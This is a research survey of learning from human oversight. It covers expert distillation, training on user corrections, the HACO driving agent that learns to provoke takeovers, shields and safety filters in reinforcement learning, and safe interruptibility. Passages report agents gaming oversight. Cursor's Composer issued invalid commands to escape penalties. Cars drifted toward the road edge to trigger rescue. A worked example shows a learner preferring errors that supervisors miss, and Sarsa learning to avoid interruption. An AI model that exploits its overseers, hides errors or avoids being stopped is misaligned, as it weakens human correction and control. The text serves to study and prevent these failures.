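- In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), an expert continued text in which the student had begun to repeat itself. When the expert always chose its most likely next token, it kept the loop going in 93 percent of cases.
- In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the expert finished the student's failed solutions. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82 to 29 percent, and the share ending in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 percent. When asked to point out errors, though, the expert was right 73 to 81 percent of the time, even where it seldom recovered.
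- In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained on problems it was failing. It came to agree more with the expert while its accuracy on new problems fell.

The expert is like the model in the two-box game that mistakes its own choice for an informed one, but here another model wrote the misleading text.

Agents that act in an environment may be easier to rescue than models that write out a solution. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the expert could still finish the tasks when it took over at the turns where it and the student disagreed most, with eight attempts from each turn. A possible reason is that an environment returns new information, such as a failed command, while a written solution contains only what the student wrote. But the expert's scores discouraged the student from delaying only when one of the expert's own successful finishes was in the context. An expert's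 ability to finish a task therefore doesn't guarantee that its scores will teach the student to do so.

Explicit rules can catch faults that the scores miss. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a training term that penalises faults such as continuing to write after the final answer. Ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 38.9 percent across three sets of mathematics problems with this term and 25.8 percent without it.

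Li and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with shared runs on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues. All the methods in the table used the same expert and the same collection of training tasks:

| Method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| full expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| on-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
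| random choice of student or expert at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In the last two methods, the expert also recorded what it would have done at each of the student's turns, and the student trained on those answers. This makes every turn usable for training, but it requires an expert answer at each one. All four methods clearly beat no further training. Neighbouring rows among the four differ by at most 13 issues, which is too few to rank the methods with confidence, although the order is the same for both students.

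### Corrections from real users

Everyday use of coding agents produces records that mix human and agent actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in 45.7 percent, for example by reporting a failure. The data also record whether a human or an agent wrote each line of the final code, so each line has a control label.

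Masking would be harder here than in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments because users also edit files directly. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), 59 percent of the SWE-chat sessions contain such edits. If a user fixes a bug between two of the agent's turns and the tests then pass, the transcript of the agent's actions looks like a success. Excluding the user's messages from the loss wouldn't help. The training procedure would also require a record of who changed which lines.

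Treating code that users keep as code they approve of is risky. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99 percent of the final code, users kept 65 percent of what the agent produced, compared with 56 percent in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate may reflect less scrutiny. Code from the agent-written sessions also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

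Researchers have so far made more use of what users say than of the code they write. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained chat models on 14,000 real conversations. Their method resembles on-policy distillation, but the expert is the same model after it has read the user's next message:

score = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

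For example, a user might ask for only "yes" or "no", get a full sentence and complain. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. Training uses the user's message only to judge the reply, not as text to imitate. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of instruction following. A smaller model improved on both tests but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions.

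*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. A separate model turns each user reply or command output into a reward of +1, 0 or −1. It also writes a hint when the reply says what to change. The users in the personal-assistant experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people's corrections.

The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that turns these reactions into rewards and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

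Composer also shows how a data filter can backfire. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A model that keeps generating its own training data can learn to produce whatever the filter removes. Lauffer and colleagues did not face this risk when they discarded repetitive runs, because their student learned from a fixed set of recordings.

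## A simulated car that learns to provoke takeovers

Reinforcement learning can make an agent depend on rescue even when every control label is correct. The clearest example comes from Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the driving method behind the formula for the mixed behaviour policy. When Li and colleagues removed HACO's penalty for takeovers, the trained car drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination.

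### Learning to drive without a reward

A person sits at a steering wheel and watches a simulated car drive among other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. Pressing a paddle beside the wheel gives the person control. The agent gets no reward for progress and no penalty for a crash, so what it learns about good driving comes from the takeovers. Its policy π maximises the average of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *H*(π) − *Q*<sup>int</sup>(*s*, *a*)

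- *Q* is a proxy value, which estimates how well an action fits what the human wants.
- *H* is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the agent varies its actions. This encourages it to explore whatever the human allows.
- *Q*<sup>int</sup> is the expected total cost of future takeovers.

During a takeover, the log holds both the action the agent proposed, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the action the human took, *a*<sub>*h*</sub>. Training uses the pair to rank them, by minimising

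*I* × [*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>*h*</sub>)]

where *I* is again 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. If the agent steers toward a barrier and the human steers away, this loss lowers the value of the first action and raises the value of the second.

The ranking applies only to states where someone took over, so a second loss spreads the values to other states. It moves the value of each executed action toward a target *y*, which is the discounted value of the action the agent would take next plus a bonus for varied actions. This is the usual reinforcement learning update without the reward.

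Li and colleagues trained on 50 road layouts and tested the car without a supervisor on 50 others:

| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| reinforcement learning with a designed reward | 1,000,000 | about 2,770 | 82% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| behaviour cloning | 36,000 | none | 1% |

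The human was in control for about 8,300 of HACO's 30,000 steps, and training took about 50 minutes. IWR and HG-DAgger had one run each, so their figures are less certain. The trained car still drove much worse than the human expert, who succeeded 98 percent of the time and caused 0.16 violations per trip, compared with 0.79 for HACO.

### How a rescue makes a mistake look good

Li and colleagues added the takeover cost because *Q* estimates the value of actions under the mixed behaviour policy, which includes human rescues. Drifting toward the road edge can therefore have a high *Q* value if it prompts a skilled driver to take over.

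The missing reward makes this worse. For a human action that the car carried out, the two losses add up to (*y* − *Q*)² − *Q*, apart from terms that don't involve that action. The minimum is at *Q* = *y* + ½. The car therefore learns as if each human-controlled step had earned half a point, while a step of good unaided driving earns only the bonus for varied actions. The amount depends on how training weights the two losses, and how far it spreads to earlier steps depends on the update rule, but the effect is to give high values to the places where people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained two value functions, which kept their own bonus for human-controlled steps from spreading this way.

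An ordinary reward can produce the same dependence. Suppose a car near the edge of the road can steer back or keep drifting, and returning to its lane earns 1 point. Steering back works 80 percent of the time, and its failures are too sudden for anyone to help. Drifting always ends in a crash if no one intervenes, but it is slow and easy to see, so a supervisor catches it 95 percent of the time and then always saves the car.

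| | Value of steering | Value of drifting |
|---|---|---|
| car alone | 0.80 | 0 |
| with a supervisor | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| with a supervisor and a cost of 0.1 per takeover | 0.80 | 0.855 |
| with a supervisor and a cost of 0.2 per takeover | 0.80 | 0.76 |

A learner that compares the recorded values will choose to drift. If it starts by choosing each action half the time, logged success rises from 87.5 to 95 percent during training, while unaided success falls from 40 percent to zero.

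A penalty *c* per takeover reduces the value of drifting to 0.95 × (1 − *c*). This is below 0.8 when *c* exceeds 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16.

Rescue doesn't always give the worse action the higher recorded value. If the supervisor could also save more than three-quarters of failed steering attempts, steering would have the higher value even without a penalty. The danger is greatest when people rescue failures of the worse action more reliably, for example because they develop slowly.

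### Removing the cost

Li and colleagues tested three changes to HACO:

| Version | Unaided success | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 83% | 349 |
| fewer but longer takeovers | 40% | 220 |
| constant cost per takeover | 0% | 23 |
| no takeover cost | 0% | 85 |

Without the cost, the car drove directly toward the boundary. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to make the human take over all the time. The test supports part of this, since the car did what would make a supervisor take over and failed without one. But they don't report how often the human took over during this version's training. A rising number of takeovers near the road edge would have been more direct evidence.

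Each changed version was also trained only once, and that run could have failed for some other reason. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with an extended version of HACO. Without the cost, the car again drove toward the boundary, and its unaided success rate was 2 percent, compared with 85 percent with the cost. These figures are very close to HACO's, and both papers report a success rate of exactly 39.7 percent with less frequent takeovers. Single runs with human supervisors would normally vary more, so it is unclear how much independent support the second paper adds.

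Li and colleagues write that an agent may "deliberately abuse human intervention", and the HAIM-DRL paper describes agents that might leave the road to "trick the intervention mechanism". The experiments give no evidence that the agents intend this. In the road-edge example, comparing 0.95 with 0.80 is enough to make the learner depend on intervention, even if it has no concept of a supervisor.

HACO's policy also could not tell whether anyone was supervising, because its inputs were the state of the car, directions to the destination and distances to nearby objects. It drove toward the edge even in tests where no one could take over, which is consistent with a fixed habit. A policy that drifted only when it could detect a supervisor would be more worrying, but even that could be a learned response to a cue, like braking when the brake light is on.

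### What HACO charges for a takeover

An action in HACO is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The cost of a takeover depends on the angle between the agent's action and the human's:

*C* = 1 − cos(angle between *a*<sub>*n*</sub> and *a*<sub>*h*</sub>)

Suppose that the agent steers right and accelerates, with the action (0.5, 0.5):

| Human's action | Meaning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
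| (0.4, 0.5) | steer slightly less to the right, accelerate | less than 0.01 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | steer left, accelerate | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | steer left, brake | 2 |

The agent receives a penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because the action it proposed then made the human intervene. A long takeover therefore brings no larger a penalty than a short one. This may help explain why the version with fewer, longer takeovers did worse, since it gave the agent fewer penalties to learn from.

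With a constant cost of 1 instead, the car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to human delay, because a constant cost punishes the agent even when it has begun to correct its mistake. The cosine cost is close to zero if the agent is already doing what the human does.

That is a plausible explanation, but the constant cost was probably also larger on average. Li and colleagues did not try a smaller constant, such as 0.2, so their test can't separate the effect of the cost's size from the effect of measuring disagreement. A fixed penalty can work, as it did in RLIF's tests on a real robot. Much may depend on whether the supervisor also takes over when the machine does nothing. If not, standing still is the machine's safest way to avoid the penalty.

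The cosine ignores the size of an action. If the agent brakes gently and the human brakes as hard as possible, both in a straight line, the angle between their actions is zero, so the takeover cost is zero too. The agent can then learn to brake harder only from the ranking loss.

### Dependence in later methods

HAIM-DRL keeps HACO's penalty for takeovers and adds one for disturbing the traffic behind the car. After 20,000 training steps, the human was in control about 20 percent of the time with HAIM-DRL and 30 percent with HACO. Over all of training, the human drove for 7,759 steps with HAIM-DRL and 8,369 with HACO, a difference that could be due to chance. Success rates without human help were also close, at 85 percent for HAIM-DRL and 83 percent for HACO, so there is little evidence that the added penalty further reduced the car's dependence on the human.

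In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024), some of the same researchers then added a rule-based driving model that can replace the human's correction if the model's own action has a higher estimated value. The success rate without human help was 85 percent for the full method, 46 percent with a constant takeover penalty and 32 percent with no penalty. These reduced versions were also run only once each. The failure without a penalty was less complete than in the two earlier studies, but removing the penalty still caused the largest drop of any change they tested.

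The same paper gives a bound on how much worse the agent can do alone than with its supervisor. Let *J* be the expected discounted reward, *R* the largest reward per step and *D* the average difference between the human's and the agent's action probabilities. Let β be the share of human control, with more weight on states where the two disagree. Then

|*J*(mixed policy) − *J*(agent alone)| ≤ β*RD* / (1 − γ)²

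The bound shrinks as takeovers become rarer, which is a reason to penalize them. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 10,000 × β*RD*. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, no policy can earn more than 100 points in total, so the bound is useful only when β*D* is below 0.01. The human still had control about 20 percent of the time late in HAIM-DRL's training, so a bound of this kind would guarantee almost nothing there.

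It also applies to the difference between supervised and unaided performance, not to how good either is. A parked car that nobody corrects performs the same with or without supervision, so the difference is zero even though the car never drives.

Another approach is to correct the inflated values directly. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that earns a reward only when it completes a task. The paper's method, PACT, first looks for a stretch before the takeover in which estimated progress fell. It then compares the values of the agent's action and the human's action at the moment of takeover. If the agent's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for that stretch, with larger deductions near the end.

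PACT averaged 82.5 percent success on five tasks, compared with 58 percent for HIL-SERL, a widely used system that trains on human corrections without this adjustment. The share of human-controlled steps during training fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. On assembly, the hardest task, success rose from 10 to 62.5 percent. PACT also trains the policy to move toward the human's action and away from its own at each takeover, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from the corrected values.

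PACT's value correction would not fix the road-edge example. Once the supervisor takes over, steering back is worth 1 point, and continuing to drift can't be worth more. Because the human's action already ranks at least as high as the agent's, the deduction is zero and the earlier drifting keeps its value of 0.95. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a related limit, where a human action ranks above the agent's but still has too low a value. The part of PACT that trains the policy directly might still prevent the drift.

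*UniIntervene* (2026) still includes an explicit penalty for human help in its training objective for robots, alongside the task reward. It also trains a separate module to detect when the robot is stuck and take over from the policy. This saves human effort, but the policy could come to depend on the module instead, which would be a problem if the robot later had to work without it.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* presents a method, AIM, that avoids the problem by using its value function to predict whether an expert would step in. Training pushes the prediction toward −1 for the expert's actions and toward +1 for agent actions that differ clearly from them. The agent asks for help when the prediction is high. Its driving policy learns only by imitating the expert, so it never maximises a value that includes being rescued. As the agent's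 actions become more like the expert's, the predictions fall and the agent asks for help less often.

AIM succeeded in 82 percent of unaided trips, close to the expert's 84 percent. HG-DAgger succeeded in 61 percent, and PVP, a successor to HACO, in 62 percent. Each method was limited to 2,000 steps of expert attention. For HG-DAgger and PVP, that included the expert's time spent watching, so AIM had two to five times as many expert actions to learn from. The expert was a trained neural network that was always available and never got tired. The comparison shows that AIM uses expert attention efficiently, but it did not test whether AIM prevents dependence on real people.

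### Avoiding correction instead of error

Penalizing the agent for takeovers teaches it to avoid being corrected. That is the same as avoiding errors only if the supervisor notices every error and never steps in without a reason.

In the road-edge example, the takeover penalty *c* therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If *c* is greater than 1, a car that a human rescues scores less than a car that crashes, which scores 0. Over a whole trip, the limit can be much lower. Suppose reaching the destination earns 1 point and an inexperienced agent needs eight takeovers to get there. At 0.16 points each, the takeovers subtract 1.28 points, so the agent scores higher by not setting off. If it stays parked, it never gets the practice that would reduce the number of takeovers.

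Milder forms of this are harder to recognise. Li and colleagues trained cars that drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, which they attribute to supervisors usually slowing the car down when they rescued it. The penalty for takeovers may have contributed, since a slow car gives people less reason to step in, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations. According to *ReF-HIL*, some methods for robots deliberately choose conservative actions to reduce the risk of intervention. This makes sense where caution prevents accidents, but it can also leave the robot unable to finish its task.

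An agent could also learn to make errors that people miss. Suppose that two faulty manoeuvres both cause a collision unless the supervisor steps in. The supervisor catches the first nine times out of ten and the second only one time in ten. If each takeover carries a penalty of 0.2 and nothing else is penalised, the average penalty is 0.18 for the first manoeuvre and 0.02 for the second. The learner will prefer the second, although it causes nine times as many collisions. This can happen without any intent to hide errors, because the average penalty is lower for errors the supervisor notices less often. None of these studies tested for this effect.

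Also penalizing collisions removes the advantage. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 point, the average penalty is 0.28 for the first manoeuvre and 0.92 for the second. HACO's simulator already records collisions, but Li and colleagues kept them out of training because they wanted the agent to learn from human involvement alone. Outside a simulator, some errors go unrecorded, and penalizing them requires someone to review a sample of the stretches in which nobody took over.

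## Game-playing agents whose protection is removed

HACO's car depended on rescue because rescue made its mistakes look good. Agents can also fail without protection for other reasons. These are easiest to study in games and simulations, where researchers can switch the protection off and let an agent fail thousands of times.

### Blocked moves in Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) treated a harmless move in the video game Pong, letting the paddle enter a strip at the bottom of the screen, as a catastrophe the agent must avoid. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours. Whenever the agent was about to move the paddle into the strip, the person sent the game a safe action instead and gave the agent a large penalty.

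The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking while the game ran at full speed. The agent mastered Pong without a catastrophe, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000.

Four hours were enough only because a beginner attempts the forbidden move so often. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed an attempt, and the classifier needed 120 attempts to learn from:

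0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt. Collecting 120 such observations at that stage would have taken about 110 days.

Blocking can also distort the data. In Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. After a person blocked its shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the person would have needed 70 hours to collect enough examples, so they started some games in the centre or on the right.

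Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted the forbidden move 0.012 times per episode, or about once in 83 episodes. To find out why, the researchers varied two things. They either let the network continue training or froze it, and they had the agent either sample its actions at random from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one:

| Network | Choice of action | Attempts per episode |
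|---|---|---|
| still training | sampled | 0.012 |
| still training | most probable | 0.079 |
| frozen | sampled | 0.003 |
| frozen | most probable | 0 |

While the network was still training, the rate of attempts rose when the agent always took the most probable action, so random sampling had not caused them. Freezing the network lowered the rate whether the agent sampled its actions or took the most probable one.

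Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. A neural network can forget something it has learned as it trains on new data, and an agent that avoids the strip produces almost no new data about the penalty. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability is high, the agent soon tries the move again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid the move. Freezing the policy does not ensure safety, because a policy frozen when the probability is high would keep attempting the move.

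Forgetting differs from reliance on rescue. The Pong agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt, so it gained nothing from being blocked. Forgetting also occurs without protection. A comparison agent received the same penalties, but nobody blocked its moves after the first phase. It kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could win in a game.

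The classifier in this scheme never stops blocking. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier scheme and describes when the human can "retire". In a small enough environment, this may be once the agent has attempted every forbidden action, because a stored table can then do the blocking. In both schemes, the blocking continues after the human leaves, and the agent gets no sign that anyone blocked it. In the earlier scheme, it observes only a large penalty and finds itself where it was before.

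### Shields and the game of Snake

A shield is an automatic filter that blocks unsafe actions. It usually relies on a model of the environment rather than examples of human decisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

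Both kinds of shield calculate the risk of each action, which is the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.2, 4 and 30 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the shield allows only the first. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, a pre-shield allows the least risky one.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested what agents learn when they train with a shield. They used a two-player version of Snake in which each player steers a snake toward apples and must not run into either snake. They trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to win by cutting off its opponent. One had no shield, one had a strict shield with a threshold of 1 percent, and two had "informed" shields, one strict and one with a threshold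 of 50 percent. The informed shields also deducted 100 points for each blocked action, the same as the penalty for losing a game.

During training, all three shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games with the strict shield on and 1,000 games with no shield:

| Training | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield off |
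|---|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 913 | 96.0 | 870 | 78.1 |
| strict shield | 906 | 93.3 | 698 | 39.1 |
| strict shield with fines | 919 | 97.5 | 776 | 60.3 |
| permissive shield with fines | 925 | 96.9 | 741 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the differences in wins are small enough to be due to chance, so the shielded agents' lead during training came mostly from the shield's help. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 94 more games than the best of the others. A new training run might change the size of these gaps, but among more cautious agents, rewarded mainly for eating apples, the one trained without a shield also did best when playing without one.

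The strict shield prevented collisions, so an agent trained without fines seldom if ever received the penalty for one. A dangerous move could therefore look as good as a safe one, which explains that agent's result. Fines should have supplied the missing information, but they closed less than half of the gap in wins. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because a fine punishes a move that might lead to a collision later, instead of the move that immediately causes one.

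The size of the penalties may also matter. A move with a 2 percent risk of losing the game reduces the score by 2 points on average, and one with a 90 percent risk reduces it by 90. The strict shield deducts 100 points for either move, so an agent that later has to choose between them without a shield won't have learned from the penalties which is safer.

### Fading the shield out

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) looked for a better way to remove a shield. They used six grid worlds in which the agent has incomplete information, for example because patrolling robots are out of sight. Their shield tracks every situation the agent might be in and allows an action only if it leaves the agent a guaranteed way to avoid harm. Building the shield requires knowing which events are possible, but not how likely they are.

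Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In one version, the researchers switched the shield off after episode 1,000. In another, they faded it out from that point, applying it with a probability *p* that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When *p* is 0.9, the shield is inactive about one time in ten, so an unsafe action occasionally has its real consequences. The agent can learn from these while the shield still prevents most accidents. By the time *p* is close to 0, the agent should rarely choose an unsafe action.

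The numbers of safety violations, averaged over the six worlds, were:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out | 27 | 5 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, and the shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes. After the sudden switch-off, the agent therefore violated the safety rule in about 47 percent of the remaining training episodes. With the gradual schedule, the figure was below 1 percent.

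Carr and colleagues describe an agent whose shield is suddenly switched off as overly reliant on it. This may mean only that the agent lacked experience, because the shield had removed unsafe actions from the available choices, so the agent could never try one and see what happened. But the agent might also have learned to pass close to hazards because the shield made this safe. Counting violations doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

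Even the agent whose shield was removed abruptly ended up with half as many violations as the agent that never had one. In Snake, by contrast, shielded training left agents worse off. One likely reason is that the grid-world agents trained for another 4,000 episodes after losing the shield, while the Snake agents got no training without theirs. The shield also made the goal much easier to reach. In one maze, an agent moving at random without the shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

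Fading out a shield means accepting some accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend removal mainly where a shield is stricter than necessary and some violations would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

### Three causes of failure

An agent that fails after losing its protection may never have seen what the blocked actions lead to. It may have seen the consequences and forgotten them. Or it may have learned to use the protection, as HACO's car did. The Snake and grid-world experiments show that removal can cause failures, but they can't fully separate these causes. Other designs can:

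| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| never saw the consequences | add examples of dangerous states, with credit for actions already correct | fewer failures after removal |
| forgot the consequences | freeze a version that avoids the forbidden action | attempts stop |
| learned to use the protection | keep the same protection, but stop crediting blocked actions with safe outcomes | fewer failures after removal |

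The Pong experiment used the second test. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, combined the other two in a simulation of robots that have to cross paths without colliding. During training, a filter changed unsafe actions just enough to make them safe. The researchers then removed it and tested each method in 300 episodes with three robots and four obstacles. They also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles:

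| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7% |

Soft actor-critic can credit an unsafe proposal with the safe result that the filter produced, whereas implicit Q-learning learns only from executed actions. Switching to implicit Q-learning reduced collisions from 98.3 to 8 percent, which suggests that misplaced credit caused most of the failures with three robots. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, which may account for part of the reduction.

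Distillation supplies the missing experience without putting any robot in danger. The method generates states in which robots are close to obstacles or to each other and moving toward them. It records how the filter would correct a simple controller in each state and trains the policy to imitate the corrected actions. Adding these examples to implicit Q-learning removed the remaining collisions in the three-robot test, which suggests that gaps in the data caused them. With 16 robots, both methods collided in every episode without distillation, because correct credit was not enough in crowded situations that the training data had never covered.

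The order of the tests matters because distillation also eliminated collisions for soft actor-critic in the three-robot test. If Gadipudi and colleagues had tried only that combination, they might have blamed all the failures on missing experience.

### The case for leaving the filter on

Könighofer and colleagues conclude from the Snake results that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger argument, proving that a permanent filter need not reduce what the agent can achieve, as long as the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one.

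The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so the best result with the filter is at least as good as the best result of any safe policy. The filter also lets only safe actions reach the environment, so any policy combined with it acts as a safe policy and can't do better than the best safe policy. The two best results are therefore equal.

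If the filter stays on in deployment, an unsafe proposal is harmless because the filter always replaces it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical". Its policies learn from the effects of being overridden during training and develop strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

Oh and colleagues' theorem requires several conditions:

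- The filter must recognise every action after which safety can no longer be guaranteed, and allow all others.
- Each episode must start in a state from which the agent can stay safe.
- The environment and rewards must follow rules that don't change over time, and the rewards must be bounded.
- The same filter must remain on after training.

If the filter is too strict, it may block the best safe action. If it misses an unsafe action, the safety guarantee fails. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, one filter checked whether the car could still reach a safe stop after each proposed action. It prevented every violation in all five training runs on each of the two tasks. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with two methods that used no filter. Policies trained with either filter ended up with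 at least as much reward as those trained without one.

Filters for more complex robots are further from this ideal. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested one on several vision-language-action models, using an exact simulator to predict outcomes. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and benchmark. But in one combination it rose from 40.4 to only 63.4 percent, so more than a third of the episodes remained unsafe.

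According to Pranger and Könighofer, shielding also requires a suitable model of the environment, which can take considerable effort to build, and their current tool works only when the number of possible states is small. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. Their shield looks several steps ahead and uses simulated experience to choose a better route.

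Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter mainly because of the computation it requires. A filter for a team of robots has to consider every pair, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three robots to 190 with twenty. For twenty robots, the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time between control steps, and needed every robot's state and proposed action. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only what that robot could sense nearby.

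There is good evidence that some robots can work without a filter after training with one. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that trained with a filter and an added safety reward, then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. But when Gadipudi and colleagues applied this method to robot teams with local sensing, the robots collided in up to 44 percent of episodes, compared with at most 2.7 percent for a single robot. Their own policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three robots. On real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

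Knowing how a policy behaves without its filter is useful even if the filter stays on. Suppose a filter fails completely in one episode out of 1,000 and works perfectly in the rest. A policy that collides in 98.3 percent of unfiltered episodes would then collide about once per 1,000 episodes, while one that collides in 8 percent would collide once per 12,500. Tests with the filter on would rarely reveal this difference, but developers can measure it safely in a simulator.

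## Which learning rules take the overseer into account

Two reinforcement learners trained under the same overseer can end up with different policies, depending on which next action the learning rule uses and which action the log stores. One learns to act as if nobody will intervene again, while the other learns values that include future interventions, so its policy depends on how the overseer tends to intervene.

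### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and a robot that maximises its reward learns to stay indoors, although its designers still want it to fetch boxes.

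Their first step is to change what happens when someone presses the stop button. If a person carries the robot inside, the interruption looks like part of the task, as if going outside simply led to losing a turn. If the button instead makes the robot drive itself inside, the record contains an ordinary action with its ordinary result, and a learning rule can evaluate that action separately from the decision to go out. With π for the agent's own policy and π<sub>INT</sub> for the policy it follows when interrupted, the probability of executing action *a* in state *s* is

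θ*I*(*s*) π<sub>INT</sub>(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

*I*(*s*) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state *s*, and θ limits how often an interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and π<sub>INT</sub>, some schedule that raises θ to 1 lets its own policy π become as good as the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again.

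Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, is not, because it learns the value of the behaviour that occurs, including interruptions. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 points per step by staying in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 point per step by also visiting a place where an interruption removes that step's reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the other option is worth 2 without interruptions. If at least half of the visits are interrupted, the other option is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. A small change to Sarsa's update makes it safely interruptible too.

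The proofs require a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, bounded rewards, and suitable learning rates. The agent must gradually stop exploring at random, but still carry out every action in every state infinitely often. This last condition is the reason for θ, because if the button always worked, the agent might never carry out the action that the interruption replaces, and so never learn its value.

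The drawback is that the button sometimes fails. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* = 1, the button would fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but gives the agent less experience of the replaced actions. For a robot at the edge of a cliff, one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, even a rare failure would be hard to accept outside a simulator.

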